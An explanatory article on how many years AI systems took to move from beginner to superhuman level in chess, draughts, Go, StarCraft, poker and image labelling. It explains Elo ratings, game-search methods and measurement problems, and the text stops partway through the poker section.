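# Why the time from amateur to superhuman varies so much across AI domains

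## What does it mean for an AI to cross the range of human skill?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has overtaken people at many tasks, but the time it took to improve from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human varies enormously. In chess this took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). For labelling photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection of images, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) dates the rise from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one to 2012–2015, a span of three years. Computers reached beginner level at chess 55 years earlier than at labelling photographs, but then took about sixteen times as long to reach the top of the range. Some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves or the computers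 of the day, and some may come from where researchers set the start and end points.

The crossing time matters because it limits how long people can watch a capability grow before it exceeds their own. An online discussion post, *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, connects this to safety, arguing that a wider human range means a longer interval between AI that can affect the economy and AI that can threaten human existence.

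### Where a crossing starts and ends

The human range at a task is the span of performance from beginners to the best human. A skill band is a named part of that range, such as beginner, amateur, professional or champion. The crossing time is the number of years from when an AI first matches beginners to when an AI first surpasses the best humans.

The first AI at beginner level and the first at superhuman level are usually different programs, written decades apart by different people. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against copies of itself and passed human level within hours of training. Those hours don't measure how long AI took to cross the human range, because programs of beginner strength had already existed for decades. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* leaves them out for the same reason, though it suggests that such leaps may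 be the better guide to future systems.

The time an AI takes to cross the range of human skill depends on which skill levels mark the start and end. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives two figures for Go. Programs took twenty years to go from weaker than children playing with a heavy handicap to stronger than anyone alive, and six months to go from never having won a professional game to dominating the world champion. Both figures are fair, but the six months cover only the top of the human range.

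Much of the recent evidence has this problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI models have repeatedly gone from well below experts to matching or beating them in one to two years. It compares the models with human baselines, which are the measured scores of a stated group of people on the same test. One case is GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In late 2023, experts with doctoral-level training scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models had passed the experts.

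But 39% is well above a beginner's score. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, which places groups of people and AI models on one scale, lists a score of 22% for people with doctoral training in other subjects on a subset of the same questions. Random guessing among the four options yields 25%. Because the test can't distinguish a beginner from a clever outsider, the one or two years cover only the upper part of the human range and should not be compared directly with the 49 years for chess.

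At the other end of the range, an AI is superhuman when it scores better than the best human on the chosen measure of the task. The choice of measure can move the date by years. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. If the 1997 match is the endpoint, AI took 40 years to cross the human range in chess.

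### The AI Impacts project and its three intervals

Most of the systematic histories come from AI Impacts, an organisation that researches the future of AI. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, asked how long AI would take to get from ordinary human ability to Einstein's. Grace was responding partly to a popular argument that human brains are so alike that AI would pass through the whole human range almost at once. The evidence came mainly from games, where AI took about four decades to cross the range in chess and about two in backgammon. The clearest fast cases Grace knew of were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic. Grace conceded that board games are similar enough to one another that they might all be exceptions.

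Detailed histories followed, mainly between 2018 and 2020. The first, from November 2018, covered diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye. In October 2020, AI Impacts (2020) added five more, on chess, Go, English draughts (checkers), the video game StarCraft and ImageNet. The collection was never finished, and its index page, AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, was still labelled a "stub" when it was last revised in October 2022.

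The 2020 histories divide progress into three intervals. One runs from the first attempt at the task to beginner level, the next from beginner to superhuman, and the last covers progress beyond the best human. The crossing time is the middle interval.

| Task | First attempt to beginner (years) | Beginner to top human milestone (years) | Progress beyond it, to 2020 (years) | What counted as the top milestone |
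|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | at least 14 | A program's rating above the highest human rating |
| English draughts | about 4 | about 38 | 13, ending in 2007 | Six draws with the world champion, who then withdrew through illness |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | over 3 | A match win over the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 20 | over 2 | A match win over one strong professional |
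| ImageNet | over 14 | 3 | over 5 | A lower error rate than one trained person |

Chess and ImageNet show nearly opposite patterns in this table. The first program that could play a complete game of chess was about as good as a beginner, and programs then took half a century to cross the human range. Image classifiers spent at least 14 years below the range, then crossed it in three. One reason may be that a beginner at chess has barely played, whereas an "untrained" labeller of photographs has been recognising objects since infancy and lacks only practice with ImageNet's categories.

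The last column shows that "superhuman" fits some of these histories only loosely. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) labels a row of the results "superhuman" but describes the level as high professional, because the evidence is a 5–0 win over a player who ranked about 13th in that year's championship circuit. For ImageNet, nobody knows what a talented, well-practised person could score, since hardly anyone trains for it. AI Impacts used the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators.

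We can learn about the human ceiling from AI progress beyond the best human. This ceiling is either the highest level people reach at a task or the highest score that a test built on human judgement can register. Chess programs have kept improving with no known limit, so the best human was evidently far from perfect play. In draughts, progress had a natural end, because researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats that proof as the end point, but notes that a program could still get better at beating imperfect opponents. In diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, the test sets the ceiling. Researchers grade each doctor and each program against the pooled opinion of several experts, so the test cannot show that a program is more accurate than that pooled opinion.

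The dates vary in quality. AI Impacts found no transparent source for the earliest chess ratings and took its starting point from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source either. The draughts history comes mostly from Wikipedia articles that disagree in places. The beginner level for ImageNet, 81%, is the median score of five AI Impacts staff and friends. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives around ten years for the climb from just below expert level to expert level, although the dates in its text, 1996 and late 2016, are twenty years apart. Errors of this size matter when comparing domains with similar times, but they could not explain the difference between 49 years and three.

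### The Elo rating

Chess has a better ruler than most tasks. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength that rests only on the results of games. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes the idea behind it: a player's performance varies at random from game to game around an underlying strength, and results against opponents of known rating reveal that strength. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points, the player's expected score per game is

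$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a rating of 3547 for Stockfish 13, the strongest chess program of July 2021, and 2882 for the best human rating, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. Under the Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−665/400)), that 665-point lead gives the program an expected score of 0.98 per game, so Carlsen at his peak could expect about two points from a hundred games. The lead has since grown. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the best program an expected win rate of 98.8% against the strongest human ever, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 770 points.

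A "superhuman" program can have anything from a slight edge over the best human to near-certain victory. In chess, the edge was slight at the moment of crossing. Rybka 1.2, which marks the crossing in AI Impacts' history, had a rating of 2902, only 20 points above Carlsen's later record. Under the Elo formula, a 20-point lead gives an expected score of 0.53.

The full human range, from about 800 for a beginner to Carlsen's 2882, is 2,082 points wide. An average club player is rated around 1500, and players of national level are above 2000. The Elo formula predicts that the beginner would score one point in about 160,000 games against Carlsen, but it is least reliable at such extremes, where weaker players do better than it predicts. Elo ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players whose games produced them. Rybka's rating came from a Swedish list of chess computers and Carlsen's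 from human tournaments, so a 20-point difference between them is well within the uncertainty in comparing the two lists.

### Years, points and computing power

The easiest but crudest way to measure a crossing is in years. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* separates performance at a task from development effort, the difficulty of building a machine that performs at that level. Calendar time measures effort poorly, because a decade of work by a handful of enthusiasts counts the same as a decade of heavy investment. Rating points measure performance directly. A third option is to count the growth in computing power in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

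These measures can rank the same two domains differently. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average while the computing power behind them grew by 38% a year. Go programs gained 84 points a year, on computing power that doubled annually. Multiplying these averages by the crossing times, and taking the minimum of 30 years for Go, gives a rough comparison:

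| Measure of the crossing | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Years | about 49 | over 30 |
| Elo points gained | about 1,800 | about 2,500 |
| Growth in computing power | about 7 orders of magnitude | about 9 orders of magnitude |

Go programs took fewer years than chess programs to cross the range of human skill, even though their crossing spanned more rating points and a larger increase in computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power went with nearly the same gain in both games, 242 points in chess and 246 in Go, but Go programs got these increases more than twice as often, so they crossed the range sooner.

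The Go column is less reliable. Thompson and colleagues had to infer the programs' ratings from the ranks of their human opponents and the handicaps given, and their computing data begin only in 1990. The start of the crossing is also uncertain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could establish only that programs passed beginner level sometime between 1968, the year of the first attempt, and 1987. If the first program had already passed beginner level, the crossing in Go also took 49 years.

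Counting processor operations also misses the gains from better programming. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess algorithm could have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop computer from 1994, years before Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more hardware. Researchers therefore often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A crossing that looks short in hardware may be long in effective compute if much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

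Skill ranges measured in Elo points are hard to compare with ranges on a test scored by percentage. In AI Impacts' comparison on ImageNet, trained people scored 14 percentage points higher than untrained people, who made nearly four times as many mistakes. No formula converts either number into Elo points.

The choice of measure can change how progress looks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bounded measures, such as accuracy, which must flatten as they near 100%, from unbounded ones, such as the number of times the error rate has fallen tenfold. A step from 98% to 99% is tiny on the bounded scale, yet it halves the errors, and by the paper's estimate, halving a language model's errors takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. A percentage test is also informative only over a narrow range of ability. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI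 Benchmarks* explains, it cannot separate good systems from extremely good ones once both score 100%, and models now improve so fast that they pass through the informative range quickly.

Epoch AI, a research group, responded by using a statistical model to combine many tests of different difficulty into one long scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab then placed groups of people on that scale. Average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53, so the step from expert to top performer is about twice as wide as either of the steps below it. However, most of these figures are based on only two to four scores, and the order holds only without the tests that are easy for people but hard for models. With those tests included, the average human ranks above the expert.

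*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, replaces the single scale with separate scores for four kinds of skill. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have the opposite profile, so one number cannot rank both correctly. The dates at which AI passes each human group differ across the four kinds of skill.

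## How long did the crossing take in chess, draughts and Go?

Board games avoid some of the problems with tests scored by percentage, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a program can play a person directly. In draughts, even the end of the crossing is uncertain. In chess and Go, the evidence is much better for the end than for the start, because champions play in public and nobody rated the first programs at the time.

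### How a program looks ahead

Chess and draughts programs have chosen their moves in much the same way since the 1950s. According to Thompson and colleagues, chess programs look ahead through possible moves and evaluate how likely each resulting position is to produce a win. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first paper on programming a computer to play chess.

The program first lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those replies. The result is a branching tree of positions. One move by one player is a ply, so a search that covers a move, a reply and an answer is three plies deep. Following every line to the end of the game would take far too long, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with a formula, the evaluation function. A typical one is a weighted sum:

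$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each *x* measures a feature of the position, such as how many pieces one side is ahead, and each weight *w* sets how much that feature counts.

The program then works backwards from these scores using a procedure called minimax. A position takes the score of the best available move if it is the program's turn, and the score that is worst for the program if it is the opponent's turn. Suppose move A allows two replies, with scores of +5 and −3, and move B allows two replies, with scores of +1 and +2. A good opponent would answer A with the reply worth −3 and B with the reply worth +1, so A is worth −3, B is worth +1, and the program plays B.

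The number of positions to examine grows very fast with depth. With ten possible moves at every turn, looking four plies ahead means 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. Alpha-beta search avoids much of this work without changing the answer. If the program has already scored B at +1 and then finds the −3 reply to A, it can drop A at once, because no other reply can make A better than B. A search of depth *d* with *b* moves at each turn has about $b^d$ positions, but in the best case alpha-beta needs to examine only about $b^{d/2}$ of them (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007, *Checkers Is Solved*), which reduces the million positions in the example to about a thousand.

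### Chess

Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm before any computer could run it, so he worked through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move. The algorithm looked only two moves ahead. Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe in 1957, was the first to play a complete game.

Moravec's diagram puts Bernstein's program at about 800 Elo. AI Impacts also found a chart, published by L. Stephen Coles in 2002, that shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. Neither chart gives a source. Coles's date is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's later program being the first to play a whole game. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's date because Moravec seemed more reliable, and because a later start gives a shorter crossing and so avoids exaggerating the width of the human range.

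Programs then improved slowly. In 1967 MacHack, the first program to enter a tournament, drew one game and lost four against an amateur. The chess master David Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match against any program until 1977, when one called Chess 4.5 began doing well. Coles's chart shows a rise from 1300 to 2800 over roughly forty years, or about 37 points a year, which is almost exactly the average that Thompson and colleagues calculated from game records. However, AI Impacts points out that the chart apparently dates from before 1993, so its last stretch was a forecast, which makes the agreement less impressive. The forecast was still about right, which was possible only because progress had been regular enough to extrapolate.

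IBM's Deep Blue used the same basic method as its predecessors on far more powerful hardware. It had 480 specialised processors on 30 chips and could examine 200 million positions per second. Kasparov won their first match in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. Six games are too few to show which player is stronger, and AI Impacts does not treat the 1997 result as proof that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating.

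Rybka's rating is better evidence. In 2006 it was rated 2902 on the Swedish list, 51 points above the highest human rating at the time, Kasparov's 2851. If the two scales matched, Rybka would be expected to score 0.57 per game against a player with Kasparov's rating. AI Impacts suspects that programs have since helped to raise the human record, because top players study them. Without chess programs, the best human would probably have been slightly easier to beat.

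By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list had a rating of 3558. Today's figure depends on the rater. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, at 3553 in the fastest games and 3665 in the slowest. Pohl (2026), who tests chess programs, puts the newer Stockfish 19 at 3905 and the best experimental version at 3920. But Pohl fixed the 3905 as a reference point. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because programs now play only each other and their ratings no longer match the human scale. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports ratings of 4093 and 3829 for Stockfish 18 in two variants of chess.

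Human ratings have fallen. Carlsen is still ranked first, but ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts his December rating at 2804, the lowest since November 2010. The best program is therefore about 750 to 1,100 points ahead of him, depending on the rating list. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen could expect to score one point in about 75 games if the gap is 750 points, and one in about 600 if it is 1,100.

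Comparisons within one list are more trustworthy. In the slowest games on the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 166 points between January 2020 and October 2021, then only 59 more by January 2026. The earlier gain includes the improvement from Stockfish 12, the first version to evaluate positions with a small neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights). The slowdown may mean that programs are approaching perfect play. It may also reflect the number of draws, since two programs that usually draw with each other will have similar ratings even if one is much better at beating weaker opponents. In Pohl's tests, 63% of 39,000 games were drawn, even though they started from openings chosen to reduce draws.

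### Draughts

Christopher Strachey of the National Physical Laboratory in London finished the first draughts program in February 1951, and it first ran that July. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote the program that brought AI to beginner level, and demonstrated it on television on 24 February 1956. AI Impacts was cautious about how well it played, and inferred its level partly from a report that the demonstration had raised IBM's share price. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the draughts program Chinook, was more direct. His book, as quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, says that Samuel's program could easily defeat novices.

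Samuel's program used look-ahead search, but it could also improve its own evaluation function. In one procedure, two copies played each other. One adjusted its weights after every move while the other kept them fixed, and if the adjusting copy won, the fixed copy adopted the winner's weights for the next round. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. That was a modest standard, and Samuel recorded that good amateurs described the program as "tricky but beatable".

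In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's publicity called a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and was known mainly for beating local players. Chinook's later analysis of the game found serious mistakes on both sides. Nealey made a losing move in a drawn position, the program then made a mistake that would have let him draw, and he missed it. In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program still could not outplay masters.

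The public remembered the win over Nealey but not the defeats. According to the University of Alberta, many people came to believe that computers had mastered draughts, and researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored draughts for over 25 years. In 1992, when Schaeffer asked an official at Canada's main research funding agency why it had turned down an application for work on draughts, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

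Apart from a program at Duke University in the 1970s, researchers worked seriously on draughts for only about fifteen of the 38 years: Samuel's decade up to 1966 and the five years after the Chinook project began in 1989. The crossing would probably have been shorter if they had kept working on the game. It would still have taken more than fifteen years, because Chinook's team also benefited from two decades of improvement in computers.

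Chinook combined deep search with extensive stored knowledge. By 1992 it typically looked at least 19 plies ahead, and it scored positions using about two dozen features whose weights the team had tuned by hand. It also had a library of opening moves and an endgame database that listed the correct result for billions of positions with few pieces left. When a search reached one of those positions, the program could use the exact result instead of an estimate.

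Chinook's main opponent was Marion Tinsley, who by Schaeffer and colleagues' count had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1990 Chinook finished second to Tinsley in the US championship, which earned it the right to challenge for the world title. Tinsley won their 1992 match by four games to two, with 33 draws. They drew the first six games of their 1994 rematch before Tinsley withdrew because of illness, and Chinook became champion by forfeit.

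Six draws show that Chinook was close to Tinsley's level, but not that it was better. Later results are more convincing. In 1995 Chinook beat Don Lafferty, one of the strongest players after Tinsley, with one win and 31 draws, and across 1994 and 1995 it lost only once in 152 games against masters and grandmasters. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it to have been much stronger than every human player by 1996. They were judging their own program, but the record supports them. Dating the end of the crossing to 1996 instead of 1994 would lengthen it by only two years.

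The same group proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to check one by one, so the researchers worked from both ends of the game. Starting from the end, they computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, using the earlier results at each step. This gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. They also searched forward from the start until each relevant line reached the database. Captures are compulsory, so pieces come off the board quickly and the search soon gets there.

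The forward search needed to examine only about 10¹⁴ positions, because proving that a player can hold the draw requires just one adequate answer to each of the opponent's moves. The game is only "weakly" solved for the same reason. The known strategy never loses from the starting position, but many positions it avoids remain unsolved.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number in draughts, and expected it to remain unsolved for a long time.

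### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and score by surrounding territory. Ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades and nine professional dan grades. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 for his doctoral thesis. It estimated the stones' influence over the territory around them.

How well the early Go programs played is mostly guesswork. Grace's latest date for beginner level, 1987, rests on estimates from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote the successful program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the early data are poor because programs seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings.

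The methods that worked in chess did badly in Go for two reasons. The number of possible positions grows much faster in Go, reaching about 130,000 after one move by each player, compared with 400 in chess. Go positions are also harder to score. Counting the pieces gives a reasonable first estimate of who is ahead in chess, but whether a group of Go stones is worth anything may depend on a fight that will not be settled for another fifty moves, and nobody found a formula that captured this well. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go.

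Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided the need for such a formula. A game of Go is hard to judge halfway through but easy to score at the end, so the program estimates the value of a move by playing many games to the end and counting the wins. In each round, it follows moves down the tree from the current position, adds a new position, and plays out the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves for both sides. It then records the winner and updates the statistics for every move on the path. After thousands of rounds, it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

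The choice of which moves to follow matters a great deal, because random games are of low quality and the program has to spend its effort on promising lines. A common rule picks the move with the largest value of

$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *w* is the number of those games it won, and *N* is the number of times it has visited the position. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the program has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets the balance between them. With this method a program reached the level of an advanced amateur, 1 dan, on a small board of 9 by 9 points.

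DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The first was trained on games between strong human players and gave each possible move a probability, so the search could concentrate on the few moves a strong player might consider. The second was trained on games AlphaGo played against itself and estimated the chance of winning from any position. It served as the evaluation function that programmers had been unable to write by hand. The version that played the first matches combined the second network's estimate with the result of a quick playout.

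In 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, whom many considered the best player of all time, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match.

These matches were too short to measure AlphaGo's lead reliably. A 4–1 score would correspond to a lead of about 240 Elo points if it were typical, but five games are too few to establish that. Grace accepts 2017 as the date of the crossing mainly because, in October of that year, DeepMind announced a version that had beaten the one from the Ke Jie match in 89 games out of 100. Even if AlphaGo had been somewhat lucky in May, its successor was very probably better than any human.

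Before these matches, Go programs' progress through the ranks had looked gradual. A chart that Grace drew in 2013, two years before AlphaGo's first match, suggests that programs had covered most of the distance from beginner to top professional over about 25 years. Wins against professionals on equal terms came more suddenly. The first was in 2015, and a program beat the world's top-ranked player less than two years later.

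The ranking system explains part of this contrast. The top grades seem to be closer together in strength than the lower ones, so a program improving at a constant rate would pass through the professional grades quickly. But progress also sped up. Winning 89 games out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points, which AlphaGo's developers gained in five months. At the long-run average of 84 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found, that gain would have taken more than four years. Matches between related programs can exaggerate improvement, but probably not enough to explain a difference this large.

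The table gives the three intervals for each game, with chess brought up to 2026.

| Game | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to best human | Beyond the best human | Least certain date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years (1957) | About 49 years (1957–2006) | 20 years so far (2006–2026) | Beginner level, from a diagram with no source |
| Draughts | 4–5 years (1951–1956) | About 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years (1994–2007), ending in perfect play | Best human level, from an unfinished match |
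| Go | Under 19 years (1968 to before 1987) | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | At least 3 years (2017–2020) | Beginner level, from informed guesses |

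## How long did it take in StarCraft, in poker and in physical tasks?

In chess, draughts and Go, players take turns and both can see the whole board. StarCraft players act at the same time and see only part of the map, poker players can't see each other's cards, and robots have to cope with the physical world. Of StarCraft, poker and physical tasks, poker is the only one in which AI has clearly crossed the whole human range.

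| Task | When AI reached beginner level | Best result against people | State of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker | By 1984 | Beat four specialists over 120,000 hands in 2017 | Complete, after about 33 years |
| StarCraft | About 1998, on weak evidence | Above 99.8% of ranked players in 2019 | Partial |
| Drone racing | No agreed date | Beat champion pilots in 2022 and 2025 | Complete or nearly so, on prepared courses |
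| City driving | No agreed date | Fewer injury crashes than average drivers, up to September 2025 | Partial |
| Household tasks | Not yet | 12.4% success in simulated homes in 2025 | Barely begun |

### StarCraft

StarCraft is a war game played in real time. Each player gathers resources, builds bases and armies, and tries to destroy the opponent. Players can see only the areas near their own units. They choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), and each calls for different strategies.

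AI Impacts estimates that StarCraft programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, from 1998 to 2018, although those dates are 20 years apart. The start date has weaker support than the end date because Korzekwa took it from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Their impression was that a programmer could have written one able to beat a recent learner as soon as the game came out, which doesn't mean that anyone did. The two dates also come from different games. The original StarCraft came out in 1998, but the 2018 result is for StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. Counting from 2010 would give only eight years.

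The 2018 result came from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned first from human games and then by playing against versions of itself. On 12 December it beat Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, by five games to none, though TLO was playing Protoss rather than his usual race. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, a higher-ranked player who specialised in Protoss, by the same score. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, and MaNa beat a new version in a live game the same day. The professionals had then won one game out of eleven (Newcomb, 2019, *Have Hope, Humanity*).

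Players soon objected that the matches were unfair. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and in its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 actions per minute and MaNa 615. But Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa's fastest moments came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when every command was precise and useful.

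Speed matters in StarCraft because a smaller army can beat a larger one if its player controls each unit well. Korzekwa found that in 15 recorded games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, with no clear case above 450. AlphaStar peaked at almost 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that it probably won through speed, but was cautious because the figures relied on a non-expert's judgement of which commands were part of combat.

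AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, except for hostile territory, which is hidden from people too, whereas a person has to move a camera from place to place. The version that lost in January also had to move a camera, had trained for only half as long as the version that beat MaNa in December, and kept repeating a blunder that MaNa had found. It is impossible to tell from one game which of these handicaps caused the loss.

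DeepMind then built a version that addressed most of the complaints. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), it had to use the camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. One action could combine selecting a unit, giving it an order and choosing a target, so the limit was looser than it sounds. TLO helped set the limit and said the program's control no longer felt superhuman.

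This version played anonymously on the game's official server, which assigned its opponents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These put it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league, which is limited to 200 players per region. The ratings came from 90 games with each race, 60 by a half-trained version and 30 by the final one.

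The same program rose through much of the human range in a few weeks. It ranked above 84% of players after learning only to imitate human games, and 44 days of further training took it the rest of the way. Ordinary self-play works poorly in StarCraft because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a program that learns to beat the latest winning strategy may forget how to beat the others. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league that included "exploiters", programs trained only to find weaknesses in the main players. It also kept AlphaStar close to human strategies. In a simplified test, a version trained without human games had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1540 for the full method and 418 for the game's easiest built-in opponent.

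DeepMind did not show that AlphaStar was better than the best humans. Nearly all professionals are in the top 0.2% of players, so a program can outrank 99.8% of players and still have the hardest part of the range ahead. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, told reporters that 50 to 100 players could probably still beat it (Kahn, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*). Playing anonymously probably also made AlphaStar look stronger than it was, because opponents did not know whom they were facing and could not study its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that they had not directly measured how well it would do against someone who played it repeatedly. MaNa could still spot weaknesses. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

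DeepMind nevertheless considered the challenge complete and moved on. There may be no clear date for when programs became superhuman at StarCraft partly because the best-funded team stopped trying. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, 2023) makes the strongest later claim, describing a program called ROA-Star as superhuman and as needing far fewer resources to train than AlphaStar. However, its comparison with AlphaStar covers only Protoss against Protoss, one of the six possible pairings of races.

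General-purpose language models are much weaker at writing StarCraft programs. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best program, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its games against the three strongest programs written by people. An hour is very little time, and no human players took part, so the result is little evidence of how well the best StarCraft programs play against people.

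There is convincing evidence of superhuman play in Generals.io, a simpler game in which players capture territory on a partly hidden map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that came first in all ten weekly standings while it was playing. It also came first under every method the researchers used to recalculate ratings from 173,776 games among 14,616 players. In direct games, it was significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans. AlphaStar has no comparable record against the top StarCraft players.

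### Poker

In Texas hold 'em, the form of poker that most researchers study, each player has two private cards and all players share five more. Players bet in several rounds, and anyone who won't match a bet must fold, giving up the hand. The rules fix the size of each bet in limit games, but in no-limit games a player can bet any amount up to everything they have, which gives a program far more possibilities to consider.

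The minimax search used in chess does not carry over to poker. A chess position has the same value however the players reached it. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent thinks it means, and that depends on how the player would have bet with other cards.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and a player is equally likely to hold a winning hand or a losing one. The player can bet 100 chips or check (bet nothing), and the opponent can only call or fold. If the player bets only with winning hands, the opponent learns to fold every time, and the player wins the 100-chip pot half the time, an average of 50 chips. If the player always bets, the opponent should always call. The player then gains 200 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half, again an average of 50.

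The best plan is to bluff with half of the losing hands, which makes one bet in three a bluff. A call wins 200 chips against a bluff and loses 100 against a real hand, so on average the opponent gains nothing by either calling or folding. The player now makes 75 chips on average. A search for the single best move would not find this plan, because it requires bluffing at random with the right frequency.

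Programs find such frequencies with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that the University of Alberta's poker program Polaris used in 2007. The program plays through the game over and over against itself. At each decision, it works out how much better it would have done with each alternative, and adds the difference to a running total called the regret, *R*. In the next round, it chooses each action *a* with probability

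$$p(a) = \frac{\max(R(a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),\,0)}$$

If the regrets are 30 for betting, 10 for checking and −5 for folding, the program bets three-quarters of the time and checks the rest. In a two-player game, the average of its strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A program that plays the equilibrium will not lose to anyone in the long run if the players alternate seats. But it may win less from a weak player than an expert who had spotted that player's mistakes would.

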